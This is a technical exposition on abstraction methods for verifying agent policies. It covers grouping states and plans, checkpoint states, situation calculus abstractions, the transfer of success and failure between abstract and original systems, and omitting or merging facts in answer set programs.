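Skipping the intermediate states of a plan also keeps each state simple. The robot passes (2,1) on its way to (3,1) and again on its way back, without consulting its policy there. If the check followed each move, the state would have to include the rest of the plan, because the cell alone does not determine where the robot goes next. Saribatur and Eiter note in their 2018 paper that, for this reason, policy rules become more complicated when a policy chooses sequences of actions.

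### Grouping plans

The engineer groups plans with a second function, which assigns each plan σ to an abstract action â. The 2018 paper merges the grid's cells into four regions and merges the actions in the same way, so "go to cell (X, Y)" becomes "go to the region that contains (X, Y)". In an 8 by 8 grid, this reduces 64 actions to 4.

The abstract transitions come from the policy's own choices:

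Φ̂(ŝ, â) = { h(s′) : s′ ∈ Φ_Σ(s, σ) for some s in ŝ and some σ in P(s) that belongs to â }.

To find where the abstract action "go to the north-east" may lead from a group of states, one considers each state in the group, each plan for that action that the policy offers there, and each state where that plan may end. Every abstract transition therefore comes from at least one step that the policy allows in the original system.

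In an empty 4 by 4 grid with the person out of sight, the policy offers these plans from the north-west region:

| Robot's cell | Farthest visible cells | Abstract actions |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | (1,4) and (4,1) | go north-east, go south-west |
| (1,2) | (4,2) | go south-west |
| (2,1) | (2,4) | go north-east |
| (2,2) | (2,4) and (4,2) | go north-east, go south-west |

Six original transitions become two abstract ones.

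How the engineer groups the plans does not affect whether AF goal holds in the abstract system, because that depends only on which abstract states can follow which. The grouping does affect the size of the description and how easily someone can trace a failing run back to the original system. The region alone may give too little detail for tracing, and Saribatur and Eiter suggest more specific actions, such as going to the person or going a certain distance.

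### What the end states leave out

Suppose a robot stands in front of a closed door and has to get to the other side. Its policy returns the plan "open the door, walk through". The first action has two possible outcomes: the door opens, or it jams. If it jams, the robot cannot walk through.

The 2018 definition counts a plan as executable if at least one sequence of states completes it. This plan qualifies because the door may open. Φ_Σ then applies "walk through" to both outcomes of the first action. The open door yields a state in which the robot is on the other side, and the jammed door yields no state. Φ_Σ therefore records only the successful result, and the policy passes the check even though the robot may get stuck in front of the door.

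Adding a loop to every state where the agent halts does not help, because the jammed state does not occur in any run. If the policy returned the same two actions as two separate plans, the jammed state would appear as a dead end and the policy would fail. So two policies that make the robot behave identically get opposite results. The logic programs in the 2018 paper avoid the problem because Saribatur and Eiter focus there on policies that choose one action at a time.

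Looking only at end states can also cause a false alarm. Suppose a robot has to inspect the middle cell of a three-cell corridor, and entering the cell is enough. Its policy is to go to the far end. The robot passes through the middle on its first trip, so AF goal holds when every move is considered. But the end states alternate between the two ends forever, so the check reports a failure. The engineer can prevent this by adding a fact to the state that becomes true when the robot enters the middle cell and stays true afterwards.

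The jammed door is the more serious case. A false alarm takes time to investigate, but a stuck run that disappears can lead someone to approve a policy that does not work.

### Plans that succeed under every outcome

The 2016 paper excludes plans like the one for the door. Saribatur and Eiter split each decision into three parts:

1. A target function looks at the abstract state ŝ and returns one or more targets, such as "the robot is at (3,1)".
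2. An external planner, called Reach, returns plans for a chosen target.
3. A function called Res computes the abstract states in which a plan may end.

Res works through the plan one action at a time and follows every outcome. If the next action is impossible in some state, Res returns an error state, which satisfies no target. Reach may return a plan only if every state in Res satisfies the target. For the door, Res returns two states, "on the other side" and the error state, so Reach must reject the plan.

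The policy then needs a nearer target. Saribatur and Eiter describe an action *checkDoor* with the target *doorIsChecked*, which the agent achieves whatever it finds. Similarly, the robot's target for opening the door can be to have tried it, and the robot decides again once it knows the result. The jammed state now appears in the run, and the check shows whether the policy can handle it.

This works only if the grouping separates states where the door is open from states where it is jammed. Res tracks groups of states and counts an action as possible in a group if any member allows it. If a group contains both kinds of state, walking through the door counts as possible and no error state appears. Saribatur and Eiter therefore consider also requiring that whenever an action can lead from one group to another, it can do so from every member of the first group. Under this condition, every plan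 that Reach returns also succeeds in the original system.

The condition is stronger than necessary, and the search example violates it because a move by the robot can reveal several views across layouts but only one in any given layout. Plans won't get stuck as long as any action possible in one member of a group is possible in all of them. Under this weaker condition, a plan that passes the test reaches its target from every member, because Res already includes all the groups in which the agent might end up.

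Grouping can also remove plans that work. Suppose a group contains some doors that open with a push and others that open with a pull. Each door has a plan that opens it, but no single plan opens them all, so Reach returns nothing and the original runs have no counterpart. Saribatur and Eiter acknowledge that runs may disappear this way, and say the engineer would then have to change the targets.

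The verdict also depends on the planner. Reach may return only some of the suitable plans, and a faulty planner may return unsuitable ones. Under the paper's assumptions, testing whether all the planner's plans are correct is in Π₃ᵖ, and testing whether it ever overlooks a short plan is in Π₄ᵖ. These classes are the third and fourth levels of the polynomial hierarchy, which starts with NP and its complement and lies within PSPACE, so neither test is harder in the worst case than checking the policy.

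The requirement has a precedent in *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* (Eiter, Faber and colleagues, 2001). The paper distinguishes optimistic plans, which reach the goal if events turn out well, from secure plans, its name for conformant plans. "Open the door, walk through" is optimistic but not secure. Requiring security makes planning harder. For a fixed number of steps, deciding whether an optimistic plan exists is NP-complete, while deciding whether a secure plan exists is Σ₃ᵖ-complete, two levels higher in the polynomial hierarchy. *Answer Set Planning* (2022), a survey, describes how Eiter and colleagues' planning system, DLV^K, finds secure plans. The system generates an optimistic plan, tests whether it is secure, and tries the next one if it is not.

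None of this prevents the false alarm in the corridor, because the 2016 transitions still skip everything between the start and end of a plan.

### Checkpoint states

In a changing environment, few plans of any length are certain to succeed, because someone may step into the agent's way. The 2017 paper therefore drops the requirement and lets the agent stop in the middle of a plan. Saribatur and colleagues call a state in which the agent decides what to do next a checkpoint state. Write σ = σ′σ″, where σ′ is the part of the plan that the agent has carried out and σ″ is the rest. There are three kinds of checkpoint:

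1. The agent has completed σ.
2. The agent has completed σ′, and it can no longer complete σ″ even if the environment stays still from now on.
3. The agent has completed σ′, and a new plan from the policy can take it to the main goal if the environment stays still.

The sliding door illustrates the first two cases. Suppose the door starts in a lower row and the agent, which can see its goal, plans to move right twice. If the door stays where it is, the agent arrives, and the checkpoint is the end of the plan. If the door slides into the top row during the first move, the agent cannot make the second. It stops in the middle column and consults its policy, which selects the move down. The third case occurs in the supermarket, when the agent sees the person while walking to the next aisle. It gives up the rest of the walk and heads for the person.

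These checkpoints also restore the states missing from the earlier examples. The jammed door is a checkpoint of the second kind, because the environment can "do nothing" and the robot still cannot complete its plan. The middle of the corridor is a checkpoint of the third kind, because the agent may always stay there, which keeps the goal true.

However, the paper's formula does not fully remove the false alarm. It adds the state in which the agent could stop but also keeps the end state of the completed plan, so the check covers both an agent that stops and one that carries on. In the corridor, the agent that carries on still moves between the two ends forever. A policy that passes the check is safe for both agents. If a policy fails, the engineer has to find out whether the failing run includes a step at which the real agent would have stopped.

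The test for k-maintainability can also wrongly pass a policy when the agent's own actions can fail. K-maintainability guarantees success only if the environment stays still for k steps, and for this quiet period the paper uses a shorter definition that contains only the first and third kinds of checkpoint. Suppose the robot can free a jammed door by closing it, after which it tries again. The shorter definition leaves out jams during the quiet period, so a robot facing a jammed door frees it, opens it and walks through, and the policy passes with k = 3. But if the door can jam without any interference, it may jam at every attempt, so that the robot never gets through. Modelling each jam as an action of the environment makes the verdict correct, but the guarantee then covers only periods in which the door does not jam.

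Checkpoints of the second kind are harder to recognise. A program can show that an agent can complete a plan by finding one successful execution, but to show that the agent is stuck, it must show that no execution succeeds. Saribatur and colleagues find that this raises the complexity of computing a single transition by one level of the polynomial hierarchy. The whole check remains PSPACE-complete.

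### High-level actions as programs

Counting only completed executions is reasonable when the agent controls everything that happens. *Abstraction in Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2017) develops an account of abstraction for this setting, and *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) gives it in full. The situation calculus is a logical language for describing how actions change the world. A situation is the sequence of actions performed since the start, and an action theory states when each action is possible and which facts it changes.

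An engineer writes two action theories for the same agent, one detailed and one abstract, and a mapping between them. The mapping assigns each high-level action a program of low-level actions and each high-level fact a low-level condition. The programs are in ConGolog, a language with tests, sequences, repetition and free choices. In the main example, an agent takes a shipment from a warehouse to a café:

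| High level | Low level |
|---|---|
| Take route A to location L2 | Take a road to L1, then a road from L1 to L2 |
| Deliver the shipment | Unload it, then get a signature |
| The shipment has priority | The weather is bad or the shipment is express |
| The shipment is delivered | The agent has unloaded it and has a signature |

The program for route A does not specify which roads the agent takes, so the high-level action stands for every sequence of low-level actions that completes the program. An abstract action in the 2018 paper similarly stands for a group of plans, but Saribatur and Eiter start from the plans that a policy returns and then group them. Here, the engineer first chooses the high-level actions and then writes programs to carry them out.

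A high-level situation matches a low-level one if three conditions hold. First, the two situations agree on every high-level fact. Second, a high-level action is possible in the high-level situation exactly when the agent can complete that action's program in the low-level one. Third, the situations that result from the action and from its program also match. Logicians call such a relation a bisimulation.

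An action theory may leave some facts open, so each theory has a set of models, which are the different ways of filling in those facts. Banihashemi and colleagues use the models to define two properties:

- The high-level theory is a sound abstraction if every low-level model has a matching high-level model.
- It is a complete abstraction if every high-level model has a matching low-level model.

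Soundness lets the agent plan at the high level. If the high-level theory implies that a sequence of actions achieves a goal, the low-level theory implies that some way of carrying out that sequence also achieves the goal. If the low-level theory leaves no facts open, the agent can also work out the details of each high-level action in turn, without having to revise earlier choices. This makes the search exponentially smaller in the length of the high-level plan.

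The shipment example is sound but not complete. Priority shipments are not allowed to use route B, but the high-level theory does not specify whether this shipment has priority, so it leaves open delivery by route B. The low-level theory specifies that the shipment is express, which rules out route B. If the engineer adds the missing fact and a full list of the routes to the high-level theory, the abstraction becomes complete.

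To verify soundness, one checks that three conditions hold in the low-level theory: the high-level description of the initial situation is true, each high-level action is possible exactly when the agent can complete its program, and the program changes the high-level facts exactly as the high-level theory specifies. All ways of completing a program must therefore have the same effect on the high-level facts. Banihashemi, Lespérance and Mancanelli (2026) report in *An Incremental Method for Synthesizing Action Theory Abstractions* that this requirement often causes trouble. If two executions of one high-level action lead to different high-level states, they advise the engineer to replace the action with several more specific ones or add facts that distinguish the results. Their method checks each step of this work and explains any failure.

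In this setting, a program may contain choices that lead to a dead end, such as a road to a junction from which every onward road is closed. These choices do no harm, because the agent can use the theory to identify and avoid them. The robot at the door cannot do the same, because it does not choose whether the door jams.

### The agent's action and the environment's reaction

Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2023), in *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories*, extend the account to environments that the agent does not control. They divide each action into a part the agent chooses and a reaction the environment determines. For example, when the agent drives from one place to another, the environment determines whether a tyre goes flat.

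Each high-level action now has two low-level programs. The agent program describes what the agent does, and the system program also records which high-level reaction each execution corresponds to. Every way the agent program can end must correspond to some high-level reaction, and the agent program must be able to produce every ending of the system program.

The paper's example has a high-level action, *driveAndTryFix*, in which the agent drives to the next place and changes a flat tyre if there is a spare. The action has three possible reactions: no flat tyre, a flat tyre that the agent has fixed, and a flat tyre that it could not fix. The agent has to get from place 11 to place 13 on a small map. The short route goes through 12, where there is no spare, so it is a weak plan that works only if no tyre goes flat on the drive to 12. A longer route through 21, 31 and 22 has a spare at every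 stop, and a flat tyre on arrival at 13 does not matter because the agent is already there. This route is a strong plan because it succeeds whatever the environment does.

A strong high-level plan is useful only if the agent can finish each high-level action. One execution that finishes does not guarantee this, because others may get stuck or run forever. Banihashemi and colleagues give two conditions that do. The stricter one requires every execution of the action's low-level program to finish, so the agent can follow the program without thinking ahead. The weaker one requires only that the agent have some strategy for finishing the program, whatever the environment does. They prove that under the weaker condition, if the two levels match, an agent with a strong high-level plan also has a strong low-level plan that carries it out.

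The plan for the jamming door fails both conditions if the engineer turns it into a high-level action "go through the door". The solution is to follow the pattern of *driveAndTryFix* and write a program that opens the door, walks through if it has not jammed, and ends in either case. The high-level action then has two reactions, "through" and "jammed", and a strong plan must handle both. Another example in the 2023 paper applies the same idea to journeys. If the agent cannot take the second road of a route, it returns to its starting point and the action ends in failure. The paper states the assumption that the agent can always get back.

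The high-level model does not show that a goal has been reached if the goal holds only in the middle of a high-level action. In the shipment example, the low-level agent can bring the shipment to L1 by taking a single road and stopping there. Route A passes through L1 but ends at L2, so no sequence of high-level actions leaves the shipment at L1. This is consistent with the theorems, which translate high-level plans into low-level ones but do not guarantee that every low-level plan has a high-level counterpart. An engineer who wants L1 as a goal has to define a high-level action that ends there.

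## Why success in the abstract system proves success in the original

If a policy succeeds in the abstract system, it also succeeds in the original, as long as the grouping does not hide dead ends or mix goal states with non-goal states. Failure in the abstract system implies failure in the original only under further conditions.

### Which steps the abstract system contains

There is a step from group A to group B, written A → B, if in some state s of A the policy offers a plan σ that may end in B. This is the function Φ̂ from the 2018 paper by Saribatur and Eiter, without the abstract actions, which don't affect whether AF goal holds.

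The plan σ has to come from P(s). In the blocks example, if σ could be any plan the agent can execute, even one the policy never chooses, the agent could take a block off a stack and put it back forever, so AF goal would fail for every policy. When σ comes only from P(s), no run there visits a state twice.

Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, use the same construction for programs and circuits. They call the result the minimal abstraction because it contains only the initial states and steps that the original system requires. Their definition also allows abstract systems with additional steps, which is useful when the exact set of steps is impractical to compute. The following proof covers these systems too.

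### The proof

The proof needs two conditions:

- **No dead ends:** in every state short of the goal that a run can reach, the policy offers a plan. A loop that the engineer has added at a dead end counts as a plan.
- **Goal rule:** a group counts as a goal group only if all its members are goal states.

Suppose the policy fails. Since there are no dead ends, some infinite run s₀, s₁, s₂, … never reaches a goal state. Replace each state with its group to get h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂), …

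This sequence is an abstract run. Its first group is initial because it contains s₀, and the plan that takes the agent from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁ also gives a step from h(sᵢ) to h(sᵢ₊₁). None of the groups is a goal group, because each h(sᵢ) contains sᵢ, which is not a goal state. Every failing original run therefore has a failing abstract counterpart, so if the abstract system has no failing run, the original has none either and the policy works.

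The proof does not require the policy to return the same plans throughout a group, so it also applies to coarse groupings such as the four regions.

The bound on the number of steps also carries over, because each step of the abstract run corresponds to one plan in the original run. If every abstract run reaches a goal group within k steps, every original run reaches a goal state within k plans. For ten blocks, the abstract system has 50 states: 40 for phase 1, one with all the blocks on the table, and nine for phase 2. Its longest run takes 17 moves: eight to take down a stack of nine and nine to build the tower. Checking these 50 states proves that the agent completes the tower within 17 moves from any of 55,312,291 initial arrangements.

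In 2017, Saribatur and colleagues proved a similar theorem for changing environments. If the policy k-maintains the goal in the abstract system, it does so in the original with the same k. They show that every state that can arise while the environment interferes has a counterpart in the abstract system, as does every run that can follow once the interference stops. So if the policy could run for k steps without interference and still not succeed in the original, the same could happen in the abstract system.

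If the agent can reverse its actions, and if what it observes during a plan influences its next decision, then a policy that passes the abstract check for k-maintainability also reaches the goal within k steps in a static environment, one that never changes. The converse can fail, because a changing environment may put the agent in a state it would never encounter in a static one.

### Which other properties carry over

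Clarke and colleagues proved that a much larger class of properties transfers from the abstract system to the original. The class consists of all formulas of the temporal logic CTL* that quantify over runs only with "on every run" and negate only basic facts. AF goal is one of the simplest, and the class also includes "on every run, the robot stays off the stairs until it has found the person". The proof works through a formula part by part, and the step for "on every run" again relies on each original run having an abstract counterpart.

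Results proved in an abstract system also hold in the original, so results from several coarse abstractions can be combined. Clarke and colleagues checked a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers by grouping values according to their remainders modulo 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32. Each check showed that the output has the correct remainder unless the circuit signals an overflow. No two of the five numbers have a common factor, and their product, 110,880, exceeds the 65,536 possible outputs, so the five remainders together determine the output, though no single one does. The checks took just under 30 minutes in total, while checking the same formulas without abstraction was impractical.

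Properties that require some run to exist do not carry over in this way. *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (Piribauer and Zschuppe, 2026) illustrates this with a counter that goes up or down by one at each step. If the counter starts at 0, its value after three steps is odd, so it cannot be 0. But if the values are grouped into negative, zero and positive, the abstract system contains the run zero, positive, positive, zero.

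For this reason, an abstract check can show that a policy is a strong solution, but not that it is a weak or strong cyclic one. Suppose the model of the search contains only the 26 layouts, and the engineer groups states by the robot's current view. Each time the robot returns to (1,1), its group contains all 26 layouts again. Every group that a run can reach therefore has an abstract path to the person, so AG EF goal is true in the abstract system. However, the robot never finds the person in 12 of the layouts.

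### How a dead end can disappear

Let a and b be initial states and g a goal state. The policy takes the agent from a to g but has no plan in b:

| System | Steps | AF goal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | a → g | false, because the agent is stuck in b |
| Abstract, with a and b in one group | {a, b} → {g} | true |

The abstract system gives the whole group the step that the plan takes in state a, but the plan has no step in state b. The failing run stops at b while the abstract run continues to the goal, so the proof doesn't apply here.

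This can also happen in the search. The robot that goes to the farthest unvisited point gets stuck at (3,1) in the seven layouts with an obstacle at (3,2). Grouping states by the robot's position alone hides these dead ends, because the robot can continue from (3,1) in the other 19 layouts.

The engineer can prevent the error by adding a loop at b before grouping the states. The loop becomes a step from {a, b} to itself, and the check reports a failure. Adding loops after grouping does not prevent the error, because the group {a, b} already has a step to {g} and so does not look like a dead end.

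Wallner and Wolf (2021), in *Skeleton Abstraction for Universal Temporal Properties*, describe the same error in coloured Petri nets, where places hold coloured tokens and transitions consume and produce them. In their example, a place p holds three tokens that are not all the same colour. The only transition needs three tokens of one colour, so it cannot fire. Their abstraction ignores colours, so the transition can fire and empty p. The property "on every run, p eventually holds at most one token" is therefore true in the abstraction but false in the original. They add loops at the dead ends of each system separately, but this does not help here. They also identify kinds of nets in which the abstraction preserves every dead end.

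This problem does not arise if the policy returns the same plans for every state in a group, because a state with a plan then never shares a group with a state without one. *Algorithms for Synthesizing Priorities in Component-based Systems* (2011) gives a comparable condition for systems made of interacting components. If the abstraction keeps all the control variables, and represents exactly when each transition is possible and how it changes those variables, then the original system has no deadlocks as long as the abstract system has none. Neither condition helps with a plan that gets stuck halfway, because Φ_Σ omits the state where that happens.

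Clarke and colleagues also warn against testing for deadlocks by checking whether the abstract system can always continue, because the abstraction may have added steps that the original system can't take. They advise proving the stronger property that the system will make progress.

### When a goal state shares a group with other states

A two-state example shows why the goal rule matters. Suppose the policy keeps the agent in the only initial state, x, forever, so the agent never reaches the goal state g. If x and g share a group, and that group counts as a goal group because it contains g, the abstract run reaches the goal immediately and the check wrongly passes. Under the goal rule, {x, g} is not a goal group, so the abstract run stays there forever and the check correctly reports a failure.

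The rule can also make the check reject a policy that works. Suppose the policy does take the agent from x to g, but the two states share a group. The abstract system then has no goal group, so the check fails. Grouping states by the four regions alone causes this problem, so every policy would fail the check unless the engineer keeps the separate fact that records whether the robot has caught the person.

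A group therefore counts as initial if any member is initial, but as a goal group only if all its members are goal states. *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2008) explains this difference using a method by Kesten, Pnueli and Vardi. An existential abstraction makes a statement true of a group if it is true of at least one member, while a universal abstraction requires it to be true of all members. Negation turns one into the other, so a group is a non-goal group if at least one member is not a goal state. A search for failing runs can thus use existential abstraction throughout, starting from a group with an initial member, following steps that some member can take, and staying in groups with a non-goal member. Every failing run of the original system meets these requirements.

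Piribauer and Zschuppe define abstractions to prevent both kinds of wrong pass. Their systems have no terminal states, and all members of a group must agree on the basic facts that the formulas mention.

### When failure carries over too

An abstract run may combine steps that no original run combines. Saribatur and Eiter (2016) prevent this by requiring the grouping of states to be proper. A grouping is proper if, whenever there is a step from group A to group B, every state in B has a predecessor in A.

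Properness lets us trace an abstract run A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ backwards. Any state sₙ in Aₙ has a predecessor in Aₙ₋₁, which in turn has a predecessor in Aₙ₋₂, and so on back to a state s₀ in A₀. Tracing forwards might not work, because the agent could reach a state in A₁ from which no plan leads to A₂.

A group counts as initial if at least one of its members is an initial state, so the trace may end at a member of A₀ that is not an initial state. Saribatur and Eiter therefore also require that initial groups contain only initial states. They forbid groups that mix goal and non-goal states as well, because a mixed group does not count as a goal group, but the traced run might pass through one of its goal states.

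Under these three conditions, failure in the abstract system proves failure in the original. With loops added at dead ends, a failing abstract run can go on forever. Tracing backwards through its first |S| + 1 groups, counting repetitions, gives an original run of |S| + 1 states, none of which is a goal state. A run that long repeats a state, so the policy can fail.

If the conditions for success hold as well, the abstraction is faithful: the policy works if and only if it passes the abstract check.

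The 2017 paper has a corresponding completeness theorem for changing environments. If the grouping is proper and the policy k-maintains the goal in the original system, the policy also k-maintains it in the abstract system. The theorem's only stated condition on the grouping is properness, but it also needs groups that do not mix goal and non-goal states. Suppose an agent moves back and forth between a non-goal state x and the goal state g, and may start in either. It is never more than one step from the goal. The group {x, g} is proper because each state is the other's predecessor, but it is not a goal group, so the abstract run never succeeds.

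We can trace a run forwards if, whenever there is a step from A to B, every state in A has a successor in B. The trace can start from an initial member of A₀, so any other members of A₀ do not matter. *Generalized Strong Preservation by Abstract Interpretation* makes the same distinction for properties of all runs. Success carries over if an abstract step needs only one suitable member in each group. Failure carries over too if every member of the first group can take the step and the grouping is suitable.

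Clarke and colleagues define an even stricter condition, exact approximation, under which every member of A leads to every member of B and initial groups contain only initial states. Any CTL* property then holds in the abstract system exactly when it holds in the original, including properties that require some run to exist.

The examples satisfy different conditions on steps:

| Condition on a step from A to B | Blocks, grouped by stack heights and phase | Search, grouped by current view | Search, grouped by everything seen so far |
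|---|---|---|---|
| Some member of A leads to some member of B | yes | yes | yes |
| Every member of B has a predecessor in A (proper) | yes | no | yes |
| Every member of A has a successor in B | yes | no | no |
| Every member of A leads to every member of B (exact) | no | no | no |

In the blocks example, any arrangement with one stack of two and two single blocks could have come from a stack of three and a single block, which we can recover by putting one of the single blocks back on the stack of two. The initial groups contain only initial states, and the goal group contains only complete towers, so the abstraction is faithful. It is not exact, because taking the top block off a particular stack of three leads to only one of the 12 arrangements in the next group.

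### Why large reductions are rarely proper

Properness is hard to check in general. Saribatur and Eiter showed that the problem is in Π₂ᵖ, a class in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and that for typical action languages it is as hard as any problem in that class. To show that a grouping is not proper, one has to find a step from A to B and a state in B that has no predecessor in A. Proving that the state has no predecessor is the difficult part, because it requires ruling out every state in A. In the worst case, though, testing properness is no harder than checking the policy.

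It is harder to find a small abstract system that passes the test. Grouping the search by the current view fails it. When the robot finds an obstacle at (3,2) and returns to (1,1), it moves from a group of 7 layouts to a group of 26, and 19 of those 26 have no predecessor in the group it left. A grouping loses properness in this way when it discards something the agent's earlier steps established.

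Keeping a record of everything the robot has seen solves the problem. The robot then returns to a group that contains only the 7 layouts, each of which has a predecessor. But there are far more possible records than views, so the abstract system is much larger. The blocks example avoids this increase in size because it doesn't need to record the labels, which never affect what the policy does or whether it succeeds.

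Clarke and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about their stricter condition, exact approximation. In their experience, it "generally allows very little simplification", so they left out most of the details and concentrated on abstractions that preserve only success.

Research on reactive policies also moved towards coarser abstractions. The 2017 paper left coarser groupings for future work, noting that they could significantly reduce the number of states, and the 2018 paper addressed them. Sarıbatur divides her thesis the same way, with one part on abstractions that preserve the policy's behaviour and another on over-approximation.

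## Building the abstract system from a logic program

The definition of Φ̂ refers to every state in every group. To avoid listing them all, Saribatur and Eiter rewrite the system's description. The engineer describes the grid, the robot and the policy in a short logic program, and a fixed procedure turns each rule into abstract rules, which form a new program. The solutions of this program are runs of an abstract system.

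### Four rules for the search

In answer set programming, a programmer describes a problem with rules, and a program called a solver finds the solutions, or answer sets. An answer set is a set of facts. When the program describes an agent, most facts include a time T, so a single answer set contains a whole run. Four rules from the search example show the main kinds:

| Kind | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
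| Effect | rAt(X, Y, T+1) ← goTo(X, Y, T) | If the robot goes to cell (X, Y) at time T, it is there at time T+1. |
| Inertia | rAt(X, Y, T+1) ← not ¬rAt(X, Y, T+1), rAt(X, Y, T) | The robot stays where it is unless the program implies that it has left. |
| Constraint | ⊥ ← rAt(X, Y, T), obsAt(X, Y, T) | The robot and an obstacle are never in the same cell. |
| Policy | 1 {goTo(X₁, Y₁, T) : farthest(X, Y, X₁, Y₁, T)} 1 ← rAt(X, Y, T), not seen(T), not caught(T) | Until the robot sees or catches the person, it goes to exactly one of the farthest points. |

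The arrow means "if", and a comma means "and". A constraint's conclusion is ⊥, the symbol for falsity, so it rejects any set of facts that meets its conditions. "Not" means the program cannot derive a fact, whereas ¬ means the fact is definitely false. The numbers around the braces are the fewest and the most facts the solver may choose. A rule without these numbers is optional and is called a choice rule. For example, {a} ← b allows a to be either true or false when b is true.

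To test whether a set of facts is an answer set, one proceeds as follows:

1. Delete every rule with a "not" condition that the set contradicts, and delete the "not" conditions from the remaining rules.
2. Derive everything that follows from these rules, starting from nothing.
3. Accept the set if the result is exactly the same set and violates no constraint.

Because the derivation starts from nothing, two facts cannot justify each other in a circle.

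Further rules select a layout and determine what the robot sees. To look for failing runs of n steps, the engineer adds the constraint ⊥ ← caught(T), which leaves only runs in which the robot has not reached the person. The 3 by 3 example has such runs for every n, because the robot can move back and forth forever. If a program has no answer set for some n, the robot always reaches the person within n plans.

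This conclusion depends on the program being correct. If the robot has no target, the policy rule requires a move that does not exist, so the program has no answer set for that run and the dead end goes undetected. Here the engineer adds the loop at a dead end as a "wait" action. Running the program without the failure constraint is also a useful check, because a program with contradictory rules has no answer sets, so every policy would pass.

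Before searching, a solver replaces the variables with values. In an 8 by 8 grid, the effect rule then has 64 copies for each time step, and "farthest" relates up to 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of cells. With the four regions, these numbers fall to 4 and 16.

### Dropping facts

Saribatur and Eiter (2020), in *Omission-based Abstraction for Answer Set Programs*, define the procedure for dropping facts rule by rule:

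- If a rule mentions no dropped fact, keep it.
- If a rule's conditions mention a dropped fact but its conclusion does not, delete those conditions and make the rule optional.
- If a rule's conclusion is a dropped fact, or the rule is a constraint that mentions one, remove the rule.

Here is their example with more descriptive names. The way ahead is either clear or has an obstacle, and the robot advances if it is clear and not blocked. The engineer drops "obstacle" and "blocked":

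| Original rule | Abstract rule |
|---|---|
| clear ← not obstacle | {clear} |
| obstacle ← not clear | removed |
| advance ← clear, not blocked | {advance} ← clear |
| blocked ← obstacle | removed |
| ⊥ ← clear, blocked | removed |

The original program has two answer sets, {clear, advance} and {obstacle, blocked}. Removing the dropped facts leaves {clear, advance} and the empty set. The abstract program has both of these answer sets and a third, {clear}, which is spurious because in the original program the robot always advances when the way is clear.

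Shortening the constraint to ⊥ ← clear would reject {clear, advance}, a genuine solution, and leave only the empty set. A rule with fewer conditions applies more often. This does no harm for an ordinary rule if the rule also becomes optional, because the solver need not apply it. But a constraint that applies more often rejects more solutions, so the only safe remedy is to remove it.

In the search program, one rule marks each cell the robot occupies as visited. Dropping the information about visited cells removes this rule. This is the only change for the robot without a memory, but for the robot that goes to the farthest unvisited point, the rules that select the target also become optional. Dropping the obstacles removes the constraint in the first table, so the abstract robot can walk through them.

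Suppose the engineer drops c from a rule with variables, such as a(X, Y) ← c(X), b(Y). Nothing then determines X, so the abstract rule has to allow every value. The version in the 2018 paper allows at most one value of X for each Y, which is too strict. If c(1), c(2) and b(2) are true, the original program derives both a(1, 2) and a(2, 2), but the abstract program can derive only one of them. The 2020 procedure avoids this problem because it works on programs whose variables have already been replaced by values, so it makes each copy of the rule optional separately.

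### Merging values

Suppose a robot puts objects into boxes, and both come in sizes 1, 2 and 3. An object fits if its size is at most that of the box:

fits(X, Y) ← tried(X, Y), X ≤ Y

The engineer merges sizes 2 and 3 into "large" and calls size 1 "small". If the rule stayed the same, tried(large, large) would always imply fits(large, large), since large ≤ large. But an object of size 3 does not fit into a box of size 2, so the original solution in which the robot tries to put it there would have no abstract counterpart.

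The procedure therefore compares what a relation gives for two groups with what it gives for their members. Saribatur, Eiter and Schüller (2021), in *Abstraction for non-ground answer set programs*, distinguish four cases ("non-ground" means that the programs contain variables):

| Case | Relation between the groups | Relation between their members | Abstract rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | true | true for every pair | ordinary |
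| II | false | false for every pair | none |
| III | true | false for at least one pair | optional |
| IV | false | true for at least one pair | optional, with the relation reversed |

For "at most", the example gives:

| Object | Box | Original comparisons | Case | Abstract rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | small | 1 ≤ 1 is true | I | fits(small, small) ← tried(small, small) |
| small | large | 1 ≤ 2 and 1 ≤ 3 are true | I | fits(small, large) ← tried(small, large) |
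| large | small | 2 ≤ 1 and 3 ≤ 1 are false | II | none |
| large | large | 2 ≤ 2, 2 ≤ 3 and 3 ≤ 3 are true, but 3 ≤ 2 is false | III | {fits(large, large)} ← tried(large, large) |

Case IV would arise if the object had to be strictly smaller than the box. Sizes 2 and 3 are both large, so large < large is false even though 2 < 3 is true. An unchanged rule would never apply to two large sizes, so the abstract program needs an optional rule that applies exactly when the relation between the groups is false.

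The choice of groups affects how many rules become optional. If the engineer merged 1 and 3 and left 2 by itself, three of the four comparisons would be uncertain, because 2 lies between the two merged values. Saribatur and colleagues advise merging only values that are adjacent in the original order.

A variable that occurs twice in a rule's conditions is a hidden comparison. The constraint on obstacles requires the robot and the obstacle to have the same X and Y, so the procedure first makes this explicit:

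⊥ ← rAt(X, Y, T), obsAt(X₁, Y₁, T), X = X₁, Y = Y₁

When an 8 by 8 grid is divided into the four regions, two different cells can have the same abstract coordinates, which is case III. The abstraction keeps constraints only in case I, because an optional constraint would have no effect, so it drops this one entirely. If the engineer later separates row 3 and column 6 from their groups, the constraint applies again to cell (3,6). Time stays unmerged throughout.

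### Extra rules for negation

Negation causes a different problem. Suppose a cell is free unless it contains an obstacle:

free(X, Y) ← not obsAt(X, Y)

A region with one obstacle may also contain free cells, but the unchanged rule would never let the region count as free. Saribatur and colleagues keep the rule and add an optional one in which the negated condition becomes positive:

{free(X, Y)} ← obsAt(X, Y), for regions of more than one cell

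A region with an obstacle can now also be free. For a single cell, the original rule is exact and the extra rule does not apply.

If a rule has several negated conditions, any combination of them may be uncertain, and the procedure adds rules for each combination. A rule with k negated conditions has 2ᵏ − 1 such combinations, so the abstract program can be exponentially larger than the original. Deleting the negated conditions and making the rule optional avoids this growth but produces more spurious answer sets.

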